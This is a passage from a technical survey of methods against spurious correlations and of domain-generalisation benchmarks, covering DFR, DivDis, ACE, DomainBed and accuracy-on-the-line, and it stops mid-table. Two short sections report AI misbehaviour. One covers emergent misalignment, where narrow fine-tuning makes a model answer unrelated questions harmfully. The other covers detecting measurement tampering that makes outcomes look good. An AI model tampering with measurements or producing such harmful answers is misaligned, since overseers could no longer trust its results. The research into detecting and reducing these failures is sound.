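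Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to medical data. They found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but that the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations. One possible reason is that a single internal feature can mix core and spurious information, as in the neurons that respond to both cows and brightness. A new last layer can change the weight of such a feature but can't separate the two kinds of information.

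### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

A developer who can locate an unwanted concept inside a network can try to keep training from using it. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) do this for language models. A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, h, and some directions in that space correspond to recognisable concepts. If the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the unwanted concepts, the method replaces h with

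h − V Vᵀ h

during fine-tuning. This leaves no component along those directions, so the model has to learn the task in some other way.

One test of the method concerned emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method reduced these answers about tenfold without changing the training data or harming performance on the narrow task. It needs no examples from the test distribution, but someone has to find the directions and decide which are unwanted. Removing a concept that the task requires would harm performance on it.

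### Generated backgrounds and the state of Waterbirds

For images, a developer can change the spurious feature itself. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) uses one model to find the object in each training image and another to trace its outline. An image generator then paints four new backgrounds around the object, from prompts such as "lake" or "forest".

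They first trained a network to give two versions of the same object similar representations, and different objects different ones. They then fine-tuned it for two passes with equal weight on every group, followed by four with group DRO. All the networks in their comparison were ResNet-50s. These are some of their results on Waterbirds, including DaC, an earlier method that builds new training images by recombining parts of existing ones:

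| Method | Group labels | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 70.8% | 91.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.6% | 93.4% |
| DFR | Validation | 92.3% | 93.3% |
| DaC | Validation | 92.4% | 95.3% |
| Generated backgrounds | Training and validation | 92.5% | 95.4% |

The best score in this 2026 comparison is only about one point higher than the 91.4% that group DRO reached in 2019. The four specialised methods scored within 0.9 points of one another, and the standard deviations over three runs are between 0.3 and 1.3 points. Waterbirds can still be used to show that ERM has a problem, but it barely distinguishes the methods that address it. The differences were larger on MetaShift, another dataset with changing contexts, where worst-group accuracy was 67.1% for group DRO, 72.8% for DFR, 78.3% for DaC and 81.7% for generated backgrounds.

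The generated images alone did not account for the gain. When Yadav and colleagues skipped the stage that matches representations and trained directly on these images with group DRO, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.6%, lower than group DRO's score on the original images. The method also requires deciding in advance that everything outside the object's outline is irrelevant. That suits birds, but the method would remove useful evidence whenever the object is hard to see.

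### Learning several rules and choosing later

Group DRO, JTT and DFR all rely on examples that break the correlation. If the data contains none, a developer can train several models that use different features and choose between them afterwards.

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained many small classifiers on a shared set of internal features. A classifier's gradient with respect to its input shows which changes in the input would affect its prediction most. The researchers added a penalty when two classifiers had similar gradients:

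min of Σ_i (loss of classifier i) + λ · Σ_{i≠j} Σ_x ∇g_i(x) · ∇g_j(x)

where the last sum runs over the training examples. Each classifier still has to fit the training labels, but the penalty favours fitting them in different ways.

They tested this on collages of four images, where each part predicted the label perfectly in training. To find out which part a classifier used, they randomised the other three. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier for each part. Guessing would score 50%.

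| Training method | Digits (MNIST) | House numbers (SVHN) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | 99.1% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 49.9% |
| 96 diverse classifiers | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Trained with only that part predictive | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Neither changing the random seed nor using spectral decoupling made a difference. The diverse set contained useful classifiers for all four parts. The researchers picked the best classifier using test data, so these results assume a perfect choice from the set.

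The advantage was smaller on more natural images. In a test of recognising activities in unusual places, such as climbing on ice instead of rock, the best of 64 classifiers scored 67.1% with the diversity penalty and 64.9% without it, while spectral decoupling reached 67.0%. Teney and colleagues do not guarantee that any classifier in the set will use only the intended feature. A classifier may mix robust and spurious features if the set is too small, and several may each learn only part of the right rule if it is too large.

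### DivDis and HappyFaces

Unlabelled test data can help to find rules that disagree on the test data. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) proposed DivDis, which trains one network with two or more output layers, or "heads". Every head has to predict the training labels. A penalty pushes the heads' predictions on unlabelled test images to be statistically independent. A second, optional penalty keeps a head from giving nearly all test images the same label.

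If the heads were trained only to disagree, one could classify the test images by colour and the other could always give the opposite answer, so both would be using colour. Requiring their predictions to be independent rules this out.

The developer then labels the few test images on which the heads disagree most, and keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels, although one was sometimes enough. When the training correlation was perfect, DivDis with four labelled test images did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128 labels. A person can also inspect heatmaps of the image regions each head uses, which requires no test labels.

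Independence is a strong assumption about the test data. Suppose that colour and shape indicate different labels in only 10% of the unlabelled images, and that the labels are balanced. A correct colour head and a correct shape head would then agree 90% of the time and share about 0.53 bits of information. The penalty would be higher for this pair than for a pair of heads that disagree on half the images. DivDis therefore works best when conflicts make up about 50% of the unlabelled data.

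The company Aligned AI built the HappyFaces test around this difficulty. Every image shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always carry "HAPPY" and the others always carry "SAD", so the labels could describe either the expression or the word. The unlabelled images contain all four combinations. An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words. A person can then choose the intended classifier by saying how to classify a single smiling face marked "SAD".

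The score averages the accuracy of both classifiers over the four combinations. Two copies of a perfect word classifier would score 75%, because the second would classify half of the expressions correctly, so only scores above 75% show progress. Aligned AI's method, unpublished at the time, scored 92.5% when 10% of the unlabelled images were conflicts. One commenter objected that the task is more like clustering than generalisation, since an algorithm could sort the images into four clusters and use the labelled data to identify two of them. That description is reasonable, and it shows how much the test depends on the unlabelled images, because without conflicts among them there would be no extra clusters.

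### ACE

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) replaces independence with a weaker assumption. The developer sets a lower limit on how often the intended rules conflict in the unlabelled data. With two heads and a limit of 10%, ACE takes a batch of 100 unlabelled images and picks the five on which the heads come closest to answering "0 and 1" and the five on which they come closest to "1 and 0". It trains the heads to give those answers more confidently and does not train on the other 90 images. This can turn small initial differences between the heads into separate rules.

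Across six datasets whose features were perfectly correlated in training, the best method depended on how common conflicts between them were at test. ACE with a limit of 10% did best when 10% of the images had conflicts. With a limit of 50%, it did best when at least half had them, but poorly when fewer did. The developer can estimate the limit by raising it until the loss on held-out data increases, although Daniels and colleagues already knew the test results when they chose the cut-off for that increase.

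They also tested the ordinary version of Waterbirds, where 5% of training images break the correlation. With a limit of 50%, ACE had a worst-group accuracy of 70.9% and an average accuracy of 92.8%, compared with 67.7% and 91.0% for DivDis and 51.1% and 84.7% for ERM. These worst-group scores are far below group DRO's, but ACE used no group labels, even to choose its settings.

In another experiment, a language model had to judge whether an outcome was really good or whether someone had tampered with the measurements to make it look good. ACE did better than DivDis, but a method that looks for evidence of tampering did best. Daniels and colleagues warn that disagreement alone may not produce the intended rule, because two heads can disagree over an unrelated feature.

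A developer could also combine the predictions of several models instead of choosing one. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, studied methods that adjust a trained network on unlabelled test images to make its predictions more confident. Five runs of one such method ended with almost the same confidence, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Adjusting several copies in different ways and averaging their predictions improved accuracy by about 1 to 4 percentage points. Averaging makes the result more stable but doesn't determine which rule the developer intended.

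### Do group labels give the answer away?

One objection is that many of these methods are given information in advance about which feature is unreliable. In Waterbirds, group labels identify the background as that feature, and a balanced validation set provides the same information indirectly.

| Method | What identifies the unwanted feature | When the method is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral decoupling | Data used to choose the penalty | The dominant feature is the reliable one |
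| Group DRO | Group labels for all training data | The test data contain new groups |
| JTT | Group labels for validation data | The first model's errors do not mark the exceptions |
| DFR | A small balanced dataset | The network has not learned the core feature separately |
| Generated backgrounds | Object outlines and group labels | The outline leaves out useful evidence |
| DivDis | Unlabelled test data and a few labels | Conflicts are rare in the unlabelled data |
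| ACE | Unlabelled test data and a few labels | Conflicts are rarer than the chosen limit |

Liu and colleagues' own results support the objection that JTT, which trains without group labels, still needs them for tuning to work well. When they chose JTT's settings by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels, instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both of the lower scores are below those of ERM tuned with group labels.

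Few group labels can be enough. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with only 119 labelled validation images, although it fell to 76.0% with half as many. But someone first has to know about the spurious feature to define the groups, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

Group labels may also be incomplete. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* reports that the groups in standard benchmarks do not capture all the spurious correlations in the images. A model can therefore do well in every labelled group and still rely on a feature that nobody labelled. The same paper finds that the kind of shift in the validation set can affect the performance of methods that train without group labels.

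Teney and colleagues reply that the developer must supply some extra information, but can do so after training, when there are models to compare. A few labelled test images or an expert's inspection might be enough. This is the more convincing reply, because a wrong rule is easier to recognise than to foresee. A doctor who has never thought about surgical ink could still reject a classifier whose heatmap highlights it. However, the doctor can choose the right classifier only if training has produced one.

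## Do specialised methods beat ordinary training on the benchmarks?

Specialised methods mostly lose their advantage over ERM on shared benchmarks, which compare many methods under the same rules, often on data where nobody has identified the unreliable feature. Most of the gains described so far came from datasets with one known spurious feature, and the researchers who reported them were usually testing their own method.

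### DomainBed

Papers on generalising to new environments once used different datasets, networks and tuning procedures, so their results were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test called DomainBed, with fourteen algorithms and seven image datasets. Two of the datasets are versions of MNIST with coloured or rotated digits. The others include PACS and Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four camera sites. In each run, the researchers held out one environment for testing and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each algorithm and test environment, and repeated the study three times, training 58,000 models.

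With settings chosen on held-out images from the training environments, ERM averaged 66.6% accuracy. The best algorithm, CORAL, averaged 67.5%. It pushes a network's internal features towards the same means and covariances in every environment. IRM averaged 65.4% and group DRO 64.8%. Most of the gap between IRM and ERM came from one dataset, DomainNet, and the two were about level on the other six.

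Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point, although their results show CORAL ahead by 1.8 points under one of their three rules for choosing settings. They found no statistically significant improvement over ERM.

The ERM baseline was strong. Replacing its ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised its average on the five datasets not based on MNIST by about 5 points, more than any specialised algorithm added. Many of the algorithms also reduce to ERM when their penalty is set to zero, so careful tuning should keep them from doing much worse than ERM. If the tuning procedure favours weak penalties, they won't do much better either.

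### How the choice of settings decides the result

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to choose an algorithm's settings. The Coloured MNIST scores below are averages over its three environments, each held out in turn.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST | ERM, all datasets | CORAL, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 51.5% | 52.0% | 66.6% | 67.5% |
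| Each training environment in turn, with models trained on the others | 36.7% | 40.3% | 63.2% | 65.0% |
| Labelled images from the test environment (the "oracle") | 57.8% | 67.7% | 68.7% | 69.2% |

IRM has a clear lead on Coloured MNIST only with the oracle, which selects settings using labelled test images. Suppose one setting produces a model that follows colour and another produces a model that follows shape. On held-out images from the two training environments, the colour model scores 85% and the shape model 75%, so selecting on these images favours colour. Holding out one training environment at a time also favours colour, because the colour model scores 80% in one and 90% in the other, which again averages 85%. The oracle chooses shape because colour agrees with the label on only 10% of the test images.

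A rule for choosing settings therefore relies on an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. Validation on the training environments assumes that the test data will resemble the training data. Holding out environments assumes that the test environment will differ from the training ones about as much as they differ from one another. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm is incomplete until its designers specify such a rule, and that researchers should mark any result that depends on the oracle.

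### Shifts from real use

DomainBed's creators acknowledge that its tasks are somewhat artificial, because a developer who needed to classify cartoons could label a few. WILDS instead uses shifts that arise in practice, in data such as satellite images, tissue slides, molecules and written reviews. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) summarises the first WILDS results, in which neither IRM nor CORAL improved on ERM on any of the seven datasets tested. On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, both were more than ten points less accurate than ERM.

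Such a large gap may be due more to how researchers trained the models than to the methods. Ye and colleagues compared sixteen algorithms, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet. ERM scored 94.7% on Camelyon17, and all but one of the others scored within about 1.2 points of it.

### Which methods gain on which shifts

An average over datasets can hide gains that occur under only one kind of shift. Ye and colleagues therefore estimated the diversity shift and correlation shift in each dataset. They trained a network to tell which environment a labelled image came from, then compared the distributions of its internal features in the two environments. For two versions of Coloured MNIST in which colour has error rates of 0.1 and 0.9, the method estimated a correlation shift of 0.67, below the exact value of 0.8.

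Most datasets had mainly one kind of shift. Ye and colleagues tested the algorithms on four datasets with mostly diversity shift (PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17) and three with mostly correlation shift (Coloured MNIST, a version of CelebA, and NICO, a set of animal and vehicle photographs). An algorithm gained a point for each dataset where it beat ERM by more than ERM's margin of error, and lost a point for each where it fell short by more than that margin.

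| Method | How it changes training | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | Switches off the internal features the network relies on most | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | Matches the distribution of features across environments | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | Reduces reliance on image style | +1 | −2 |
| V-REx | Penalises differences in loss between environments | −1 | +1 |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to the environment with the highest loss | −1 | +1 |
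| IRM | Penalises features whose best classifier varies between environments | −1 | 0 |

No algorithm beat ERM on both kinds of shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) calls this division particularly useful, and the division does explain why a single ranking can mislead. But the points awarded to each algorithm exaggerate the differences. SagNet received a point on PACS for scoring 81.6% against ERM's 81.5%. V-REx and group DRO received points for correlation shift only on Coloured MNIST, where Ye and colleagues used test data to choose the settings. On CelebA and NICO, no algorithm beat ERM by more than 2.2 percentage points.

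RSC suppresses whatever feature the network relies on most, without information about whether that feature is spurious. On Coloured MNIST, where the dominant feature is the harmful one, it scored 28.6%, compared with 29.9% for ERM. Its gains came mainly on datasets where the test images were of a new kind.

### Small groups

Average accuracy can also hide failures in small groups. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared the worst-group accuracy of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data, training more than 10,000 models. In their main comparison, the algorithms had no group labels for either training or tuning, so methods that need groups, such as group DRO, used the classes instead. Yang and colleagues distinguished four problems:

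- A feature correlates with the label in training but not at test (spurious correlation).
- Some values of a feature, such as a demographic group, are rare in training.
- Some classes are rare in training.
- Some values of a feature never occur in training.

Across twelve datasets, ordinary training (ERM) averaged 59.9% worst-group accuracy. DFR, which retrains only the last layer, did best with 66.2%, followed by Group DRO with 64.5% and JTT with 60.1%. DFR's whole lead over ERM came from four datasets (Waterbirds, CelebA and two collections of chest X-rays), where it gained between 11 and 34 points. On the other eight, it averaged 0.6 points below ERM.

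The type of shift largely explains this pattern. When Yang and colleagues kept ERM's features and trained the final classifier on balanced data, worst-group accuracy rose by 8.1 points on datasets with spurious correlations and 11.9 points on those with rare classes. It did not change on datasets with rare feature values, and fell by 0.4 points on those with new ones. These results support Kirichenko and colleagues' claim that ERM often learns good enough features, but only for some kinds of shift.

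Choosing when to stop training mattered at least as much as the algorithm. On six datasets, choosing the stopping point by overall validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 15.0 points compared with an oracle. Choosing by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, lowered it by only 1.8 points.

That result is useful for datasets with a rare class, but it probably doesn't solve the problem of spurious features. On MetaShift, the only one of the six with a spurious correlation and no marked class imbalance, the two rules did about equally well. In Coloured MNIST the classes are balanced, so a model that relies on colour would have a worst-class accuracy of about 85% on the training environments, and selecting models by that accuracy would still favour it over one that relies on shape.

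Yang and colleagues also found a drawback to pursuing worst-group accuracy alone. Models that scored higher on it tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. In medical diagnosis, a model could therefore miss fewer sick patients in its worst group but raise more false alarms.

### Hospital data with planted correlations

In the clinical study, Zhang and colleagues controlled the strength of the spurious correlation. They compared ERM with seven specialised methods on chest X-rays from four sources and intensive-care records from different regions of the United States. The task for the intensive-care records was to predict which patients would die in hospital. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 for guessing).

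On the unmodified X-rays, no method consistently beat ERM. The unmodified intensive-care data was a poor test, because a model trained on other regions did as well in the South (0.879) as one trained there (0.852).

The researchers then added an artificial feature to the intensive-care records. They made it by copying the label and flipping some of the values. The share flipped differed across the three training regions and was 90% at test. They chose the settings using either the training regions or a separate validation region, where the artificial feature was uninformative.

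| Flip rates in training | ERM, training regions | Best other method, training regions | ERM, validation region | Best other method, validation region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 10%, 20% | 0.305 | 0.400 | 0.678 | 0.733 |
| 20%, 30%, 40% | 0.694 | 0.726 | 0.697 | 0.757 |
| 40%, 50%, 60% | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.868 |

The specialised methods did substantially better than ERM only when the planted feature was strongly predictive in training. Even then they did much worse than an ERM model trained without the feature, which scored about 0.87. The best method also differed from row to row, so a developer choosing one in advance would have gained less than the table suggests. When the correlation was strongest, choosing the settings on the validation region raised ERM's score by 0.37, about four times the largest gain from changing the method.

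In another experiment, the researchers removed patients from the data so that death was much more common among men in the training regions and among women in the test data. ERM scored 0.652 with gender as an input and 0.766 without it. The best specialised method scored 0.782 without gender, so leaving out the spurious feature helped more than any specialised method did.

### Too few environments

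*Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2024) proposes the explanation that the benchmarks have too few training environments. DomainBed's datasets each have three to six environments in total, and Camelyon17 has five.

The argument rests on a worst-case theorem in which each environment has its own label for every input, and the learner must predict the most common label across environments. Each environment is like one toss of a biased coin, and more images from the same environment only repeat the result of that toss. In the hardest cases, the excess error shrinks no faster than 1/√E, where E is the number of environments, so halving the error takes four times as many environments.

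This construction has no core feature whose relation to the label is the same everywhere, so it differs from the problem of spurious features. It is compatible with Kamath and colleagues' result that two environments can be enough in a simplified Coloured MNIST.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of training environments in Coloured MNIST and tested on images whose colour was uninformative. ERM's accuracy rose from 67.0% with four environments to 74.4% with 192, close to the 75% achievable from shape alone. IRM's rose from 55.0% to 72.9%, and the best of the six methods in the main comparison reached 74.6%. They drew the correlation between colour and label at random for each environment, from strongly negative to strongly positive. Over many environments these correlations cancel out, so colour barely predicts the label in the pooled data used to train ERM. Having too few environments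 can therefore explain low scores, but not why specialised methods fail to beat ERM.

### Noisy labels

A different proposal concerns wrong labels. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, consider a large linear model that can memorise individual training examples, at a cost in larger weights. Suppose that the core features determine the true label, that the spurious feature matches it in a share γ of n examples, and that a share η of the recorded labels are wrong. A model that uses the core features has to memorise nη examples. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorise every example where this feature disagrees with the recorded label:

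n[γη + (1 − γ)(1 − η)]

The difference between the two is n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η). With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.95, a model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise 50 more examples if the labels are clean, but only 25 more if a quarter of the labels are wrong. Since gradient descent tends towards small weights, label noise makes a model more likely to rely on the spurious feature.

IRM and V-REx resist this effect. With a strong IRM penalty, training lowers the confidence of predictions that become very confident, which makes wrong labels hard to memorise. On Coloured MNIST, Qiao and Low found that ERM was competitive when the labels were nearly clean, and that IRM and V-REx outperformed it as the noise increased. The standard dataset has 25% label noise, which may be one reason these methods look so good on it.

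The advantage didn't carry over reliably to other data. With 10% of labels wrong and the four groups of Waterbirds serving as environments, worst-group accuracy was 61.4% for ERM, 58.8% for IRM and 59.2% for V-REx. With two environments instead, V-REx beat ERM by 2 points on Waterbirds and 4.5 points on CelebA, but IRM was behind ERM on both. On PACS and three other datasets with new environments, IRM and V-REx rarely matched ERM. Qiao and Low suggest that pretrained networks need too little further training to memorise many wrong labels, and that the spurious feature may not always be easier to recognise. In CelebA, for instance, gender may be harder to recognise than hair colour.

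### Errors from different parts of the model

Methods may also fail because they address the wrong part of the model. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, divide a model's test error into four parts that add up to the total:

1. Its error in the training environments.
2. The extra error that remains in the test environments even with the best possible final classifier for them, given the network's features.
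3. The extra error from requiring one classifier to work in both the training and test environments.
4. The extra error of the classifier that the network actually learned.

In a version of Coloured MNIST with different colours in each environment, the features separated the digits within each environment with almost no error, but the total error was usually above 80% because the learned classifier did not carry over to new environments. On Camelyon17, the largest part of the better models' error came from the features being worse at the new hospital. A new final classifier could therefore fix much of the problem on the digits but not on the tissue images.

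Galstyan and colleagues then took a network trained on ImageNet without labels, froze its features, and trained only a final classifier on Camelyon17. ERM's test error was 7.7%, down from 28.7% when the network was trained from scratch. Group DRO and IRM did no better on the same frozen features, with errors of 7.8% and 8.1%, so the gain came from the features rather than a specialised objective.

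### Does the verdict on ERM still hold?

Some of the rankings may reflect flaws in the tests. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, point out that DomainBed starts from networks trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, which resemble many of its test images. On OfficeHome, training only the last layer gave 67.9%, while training the whole network gave 65.5%, so the earlier training accounted for much of the score. On sketches in PACS, which look much less like ImageNet, training only the last layer gave 45.9% and training the whole network gave 77.1%.

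They repeated the comparison for ten algorithms, starting from networks that had learned from images without labels. On the two largest datasets, they also tested each model in two new environments instead of one, which makes it harder to tune a method to a particular test set. These are some of the average accuracies over five datasets:

| Method | ResNet-50, labelled pretraining | ResNet-50, unlabelled pretraining | Vision transformer, unlabelled pretraining |
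|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.6% | 65.7% | 71.8% |
| SWAD | 72.9% | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| CORAL | 70.9% | 67.8% | 71.9% |
| RSC | 69.0% | 67.9% | 72.0% |
| SagNet | 70.2% | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| IRM | 67.5% | 65.5% | 71.6% |

SagNet fell from fourth place to ninth in both new rankings, and RSC rose from seventh to second. Only SWAD led by at least two points throughout. It averages a network's weights over many training steps to find a solution that small changes to the weights barely affect. SWAD is not designed to find stable features, and two of the five datasets, PACS and OfficeHome, have mostly diversity shift. Its success is a good reason to average weights, but it is not evidence that averaging reduces reliance on a spurious feature.

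These broad comparisons date from 2021 to early 2024. Newer results are narrower, and they favour specialised methods when the developer knows the spurious feature, as in Yadav and colleagues' 2026 comparison on Waterbirds. When the developer doesn't know it and the model will face new environments, ERM remains a sensible default, preferably with weight averaging. No invariance penalty has reliably outperformed ERM in that setting, perhaps partly because the benchmarks contain few shifts that make spurious features harmful.

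## Do the benchmarks contain the shifts that make spurious features harmful?

ERM can match a specialised method on a benchmark because the method doesn't work, or because the spurious features in the training data do so little harm at test time that removing them gains nothing. Average scores can't show which explanation is correct, so researchers have compared large collections of models to see whether those that do better in-distribution do better or worse out of distribution.

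### Accuracy on the line

A harmful spurious feature raises accuracy on the training distribution and lowers it on the test distribution. Models that rely on it more should therefore score higher in-distribution and lower out of distribution. But *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that, on most of the shifts it studied, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher out-of-distribution accuracy.

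The researchers trained many models on one distribution, varying the architecture, amount of data, random seed and optimiser. They then plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. The study covered more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern image networks.

Before plotting, they applied the probit transform Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, to both accuracies. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so a rise from 84.1% to 97.7% counts as much as one from 50% to 84.1%. Raw accuracy stops at 100%, so a straight line could describe it only over a limited range. The transformed scale has no end points, and on it the models lay much closer to a straight line. In the table, an R² of 1 would mean every model lay exactly on the line.

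| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set collected in a similar way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, also a new test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photos, pretrained models | New camera sites | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | New camera sites | 0.536 | 63 |

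The models usually did worse on the shifted data, but by a predictable amount. In tests on CIFAR-10, longer training, more data or different settings kept a model on the same line relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy on the shifted data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers often took this pattern as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon in practice. If they were right, a developer could simply pick the model with the best in-distribution accuracy.

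Miller and colleagues were more careful and listed exceptions to the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. On Camelyon17, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital. When the researchers added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the R² of the correlation was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

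They also proved that a line appears in a simple model with two classes of normally distributed inputs. The shift multiplies the distance between the class averages by α and the noise by γ, and also moves the averages in a random direction. For a linear classifier,

Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID)

If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 97.7% in-distribution accuracy scores about 91.9% at test, and one with 84.1% scores about 75.8%. The approximation improves with the number of input dimensions, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any given set of weights, so the random movement has little effect on the classifier's output.

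A spurious correlation violates this assumption. When the correlation between colour and label reverses in Coloured MNIST, the class averages move along a direction that the classifier has learned to use. The theorem explains why lines are common under shifts unrelated to what a model learned, but it doesn't cover the shifts that make a spurious feature harmful.

### The line depends on which models are compared

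In 2023, Teney and co-authors tested a more varied pool of models. According to Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, they found that on a fraction of real-world datasets the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance was not strongly positive, and was sometimes inverse.

A small example shows why the pool matters. Let the label y be −1 or +1. A spurious feature has mean y in training and −y at test, while a core feature has mean c·y in both, where c measures how well a model has learned to extract it. Both features have independent normal noise with standard deviation 1, and each model adds the two features together. Its accuracy is Φ((c + 1)/√2) in-distribution and Φ((c − 1)/√2) at test.

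A model with c = 1 scores 92.1% in training and 50% at test, and a model with c = 2 scores 98.3% and 76.0%. On the probit scale, all such models lie exactly on a line with a slope of 1. Yet the model with c = 2 would score 97.7% at test without the spurious feature, so using that feature lowers its test accuracy by almost 22 points.

If c is instead fixed at 1 and the models differ in the weight they give the spurious feature, in-distribution accuracy rises from 84.1% to 92.1% as this weight rises from 0 to 1, while test accuracy falls from 84.1% to 50%. The data and the shift are the same as before, but the two accuracies are now inversely related. A positive line can therefore mean that the spurious feature does no harm, or that all the models rely on it to a similar degree.

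Conclusions about Camelyon17 differ widely between studies. Miller and colleagues saw no precise trend, whereas Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, using a different pool of 944 models, report correlations of 0.99 and 0.80 for two unseen hospitals. Their rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models, are lower, at 0.81 and 0.48.

### Noisy labels can reverse the line

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained small networks on a version of Coloured MNIST until the training error was zero, so the networks memorised any wrong labels. They then tested the networks on images with correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. In-distribution accuracy and accuracy on these images rose together when few training labels were wrong, but were negatively correlated when many were.

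They repeated the experiment with more than 400 networks on satellite images, after adding a correlation between region and label. The relation was inverse when they corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and the networks fitted every training label. It was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when early stopping or stronger regularisation kept the networks from fitting all the noisy labels.

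In the clean-label experiment, the researchers deliberately added a spurious correlation to the training data, and the better models still did better at test. A positive line is therefore poor evidence that a dataset contains no spurious correlations.

To explain the reversal, Sanyal and colleagues point to nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task but help a network to memorise individual examples. Consider a linear classifier that uses k of them, with weights between τ and M in size. Suppose that the shift moves these features against the classifier's weights by an average of γ, with noise of size σ, and that no output exceeded C before the shift. If C is at most τγk, the classifier misclassifies an input that it had assigned to the positive class with probability at least

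1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²))

For example, if every nuisance weight is 0.01, with γ = 0.2, σ = 1 and C = 1, each feature lowers the output by only 0.002 on average. But 1,000 of them lower it by 2, and the theorem guarantees an error probability of at least 99.3%. With 600 features, the guaranteed minimum is only 28%. In the linear experiments, larger training sets contained more noisy labels for the model to memorise, so in-distribution accuracy rose while test accuracy fell.

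This result depends heavily on the assumed direction of the shift. A shift in a random direction would push some features towards the correct label and others away from it, and most of the effect would cancel, as in Miller and colleagues' theorem. Sanyal and colleagues answer that even slight misalignment is enough and that a mixture of shifts will probably include a harmful one. That is plausible, but the satellite experiment used an extreme label-corruption probability of 0.5, so it shows that the line can reverse but not how often it does.

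### When a test set can expose a spurious feature

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) call a benchmark misspecified if its test data lack the changes in spurious correlations that the benchmark is supposed to test. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains that models can use every correlation in the training data and still do well on such a benchmark.

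In symbols, let f_all be the best predictor for the training distribution, and let f_core be the best one that uses only core features. A test set can expose reliance on spurious features if

acc_test(f_core) > acc_test(f_all)

An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states the condition in words. The correlation between the non-causal features and the label has to reverse at test time, or those features' signal has to become weak enough relative to their noise.

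The Gaussian example makes "sufficiently" precise. Take a core feature with c = 1, and suppose that the spurious feature has average m·y and standard deviation s at test, where both m and s are 1 in training. The model that uses both features scores Φ((1 + m)/√(1 + s²)), and the core feature alone gives Φ(1). The core feature is therefore better when

1 + m < √(1 + s²)

| Spurious feature at test | m | s | Both features | Core feature only |
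|---|---|---|---|---|
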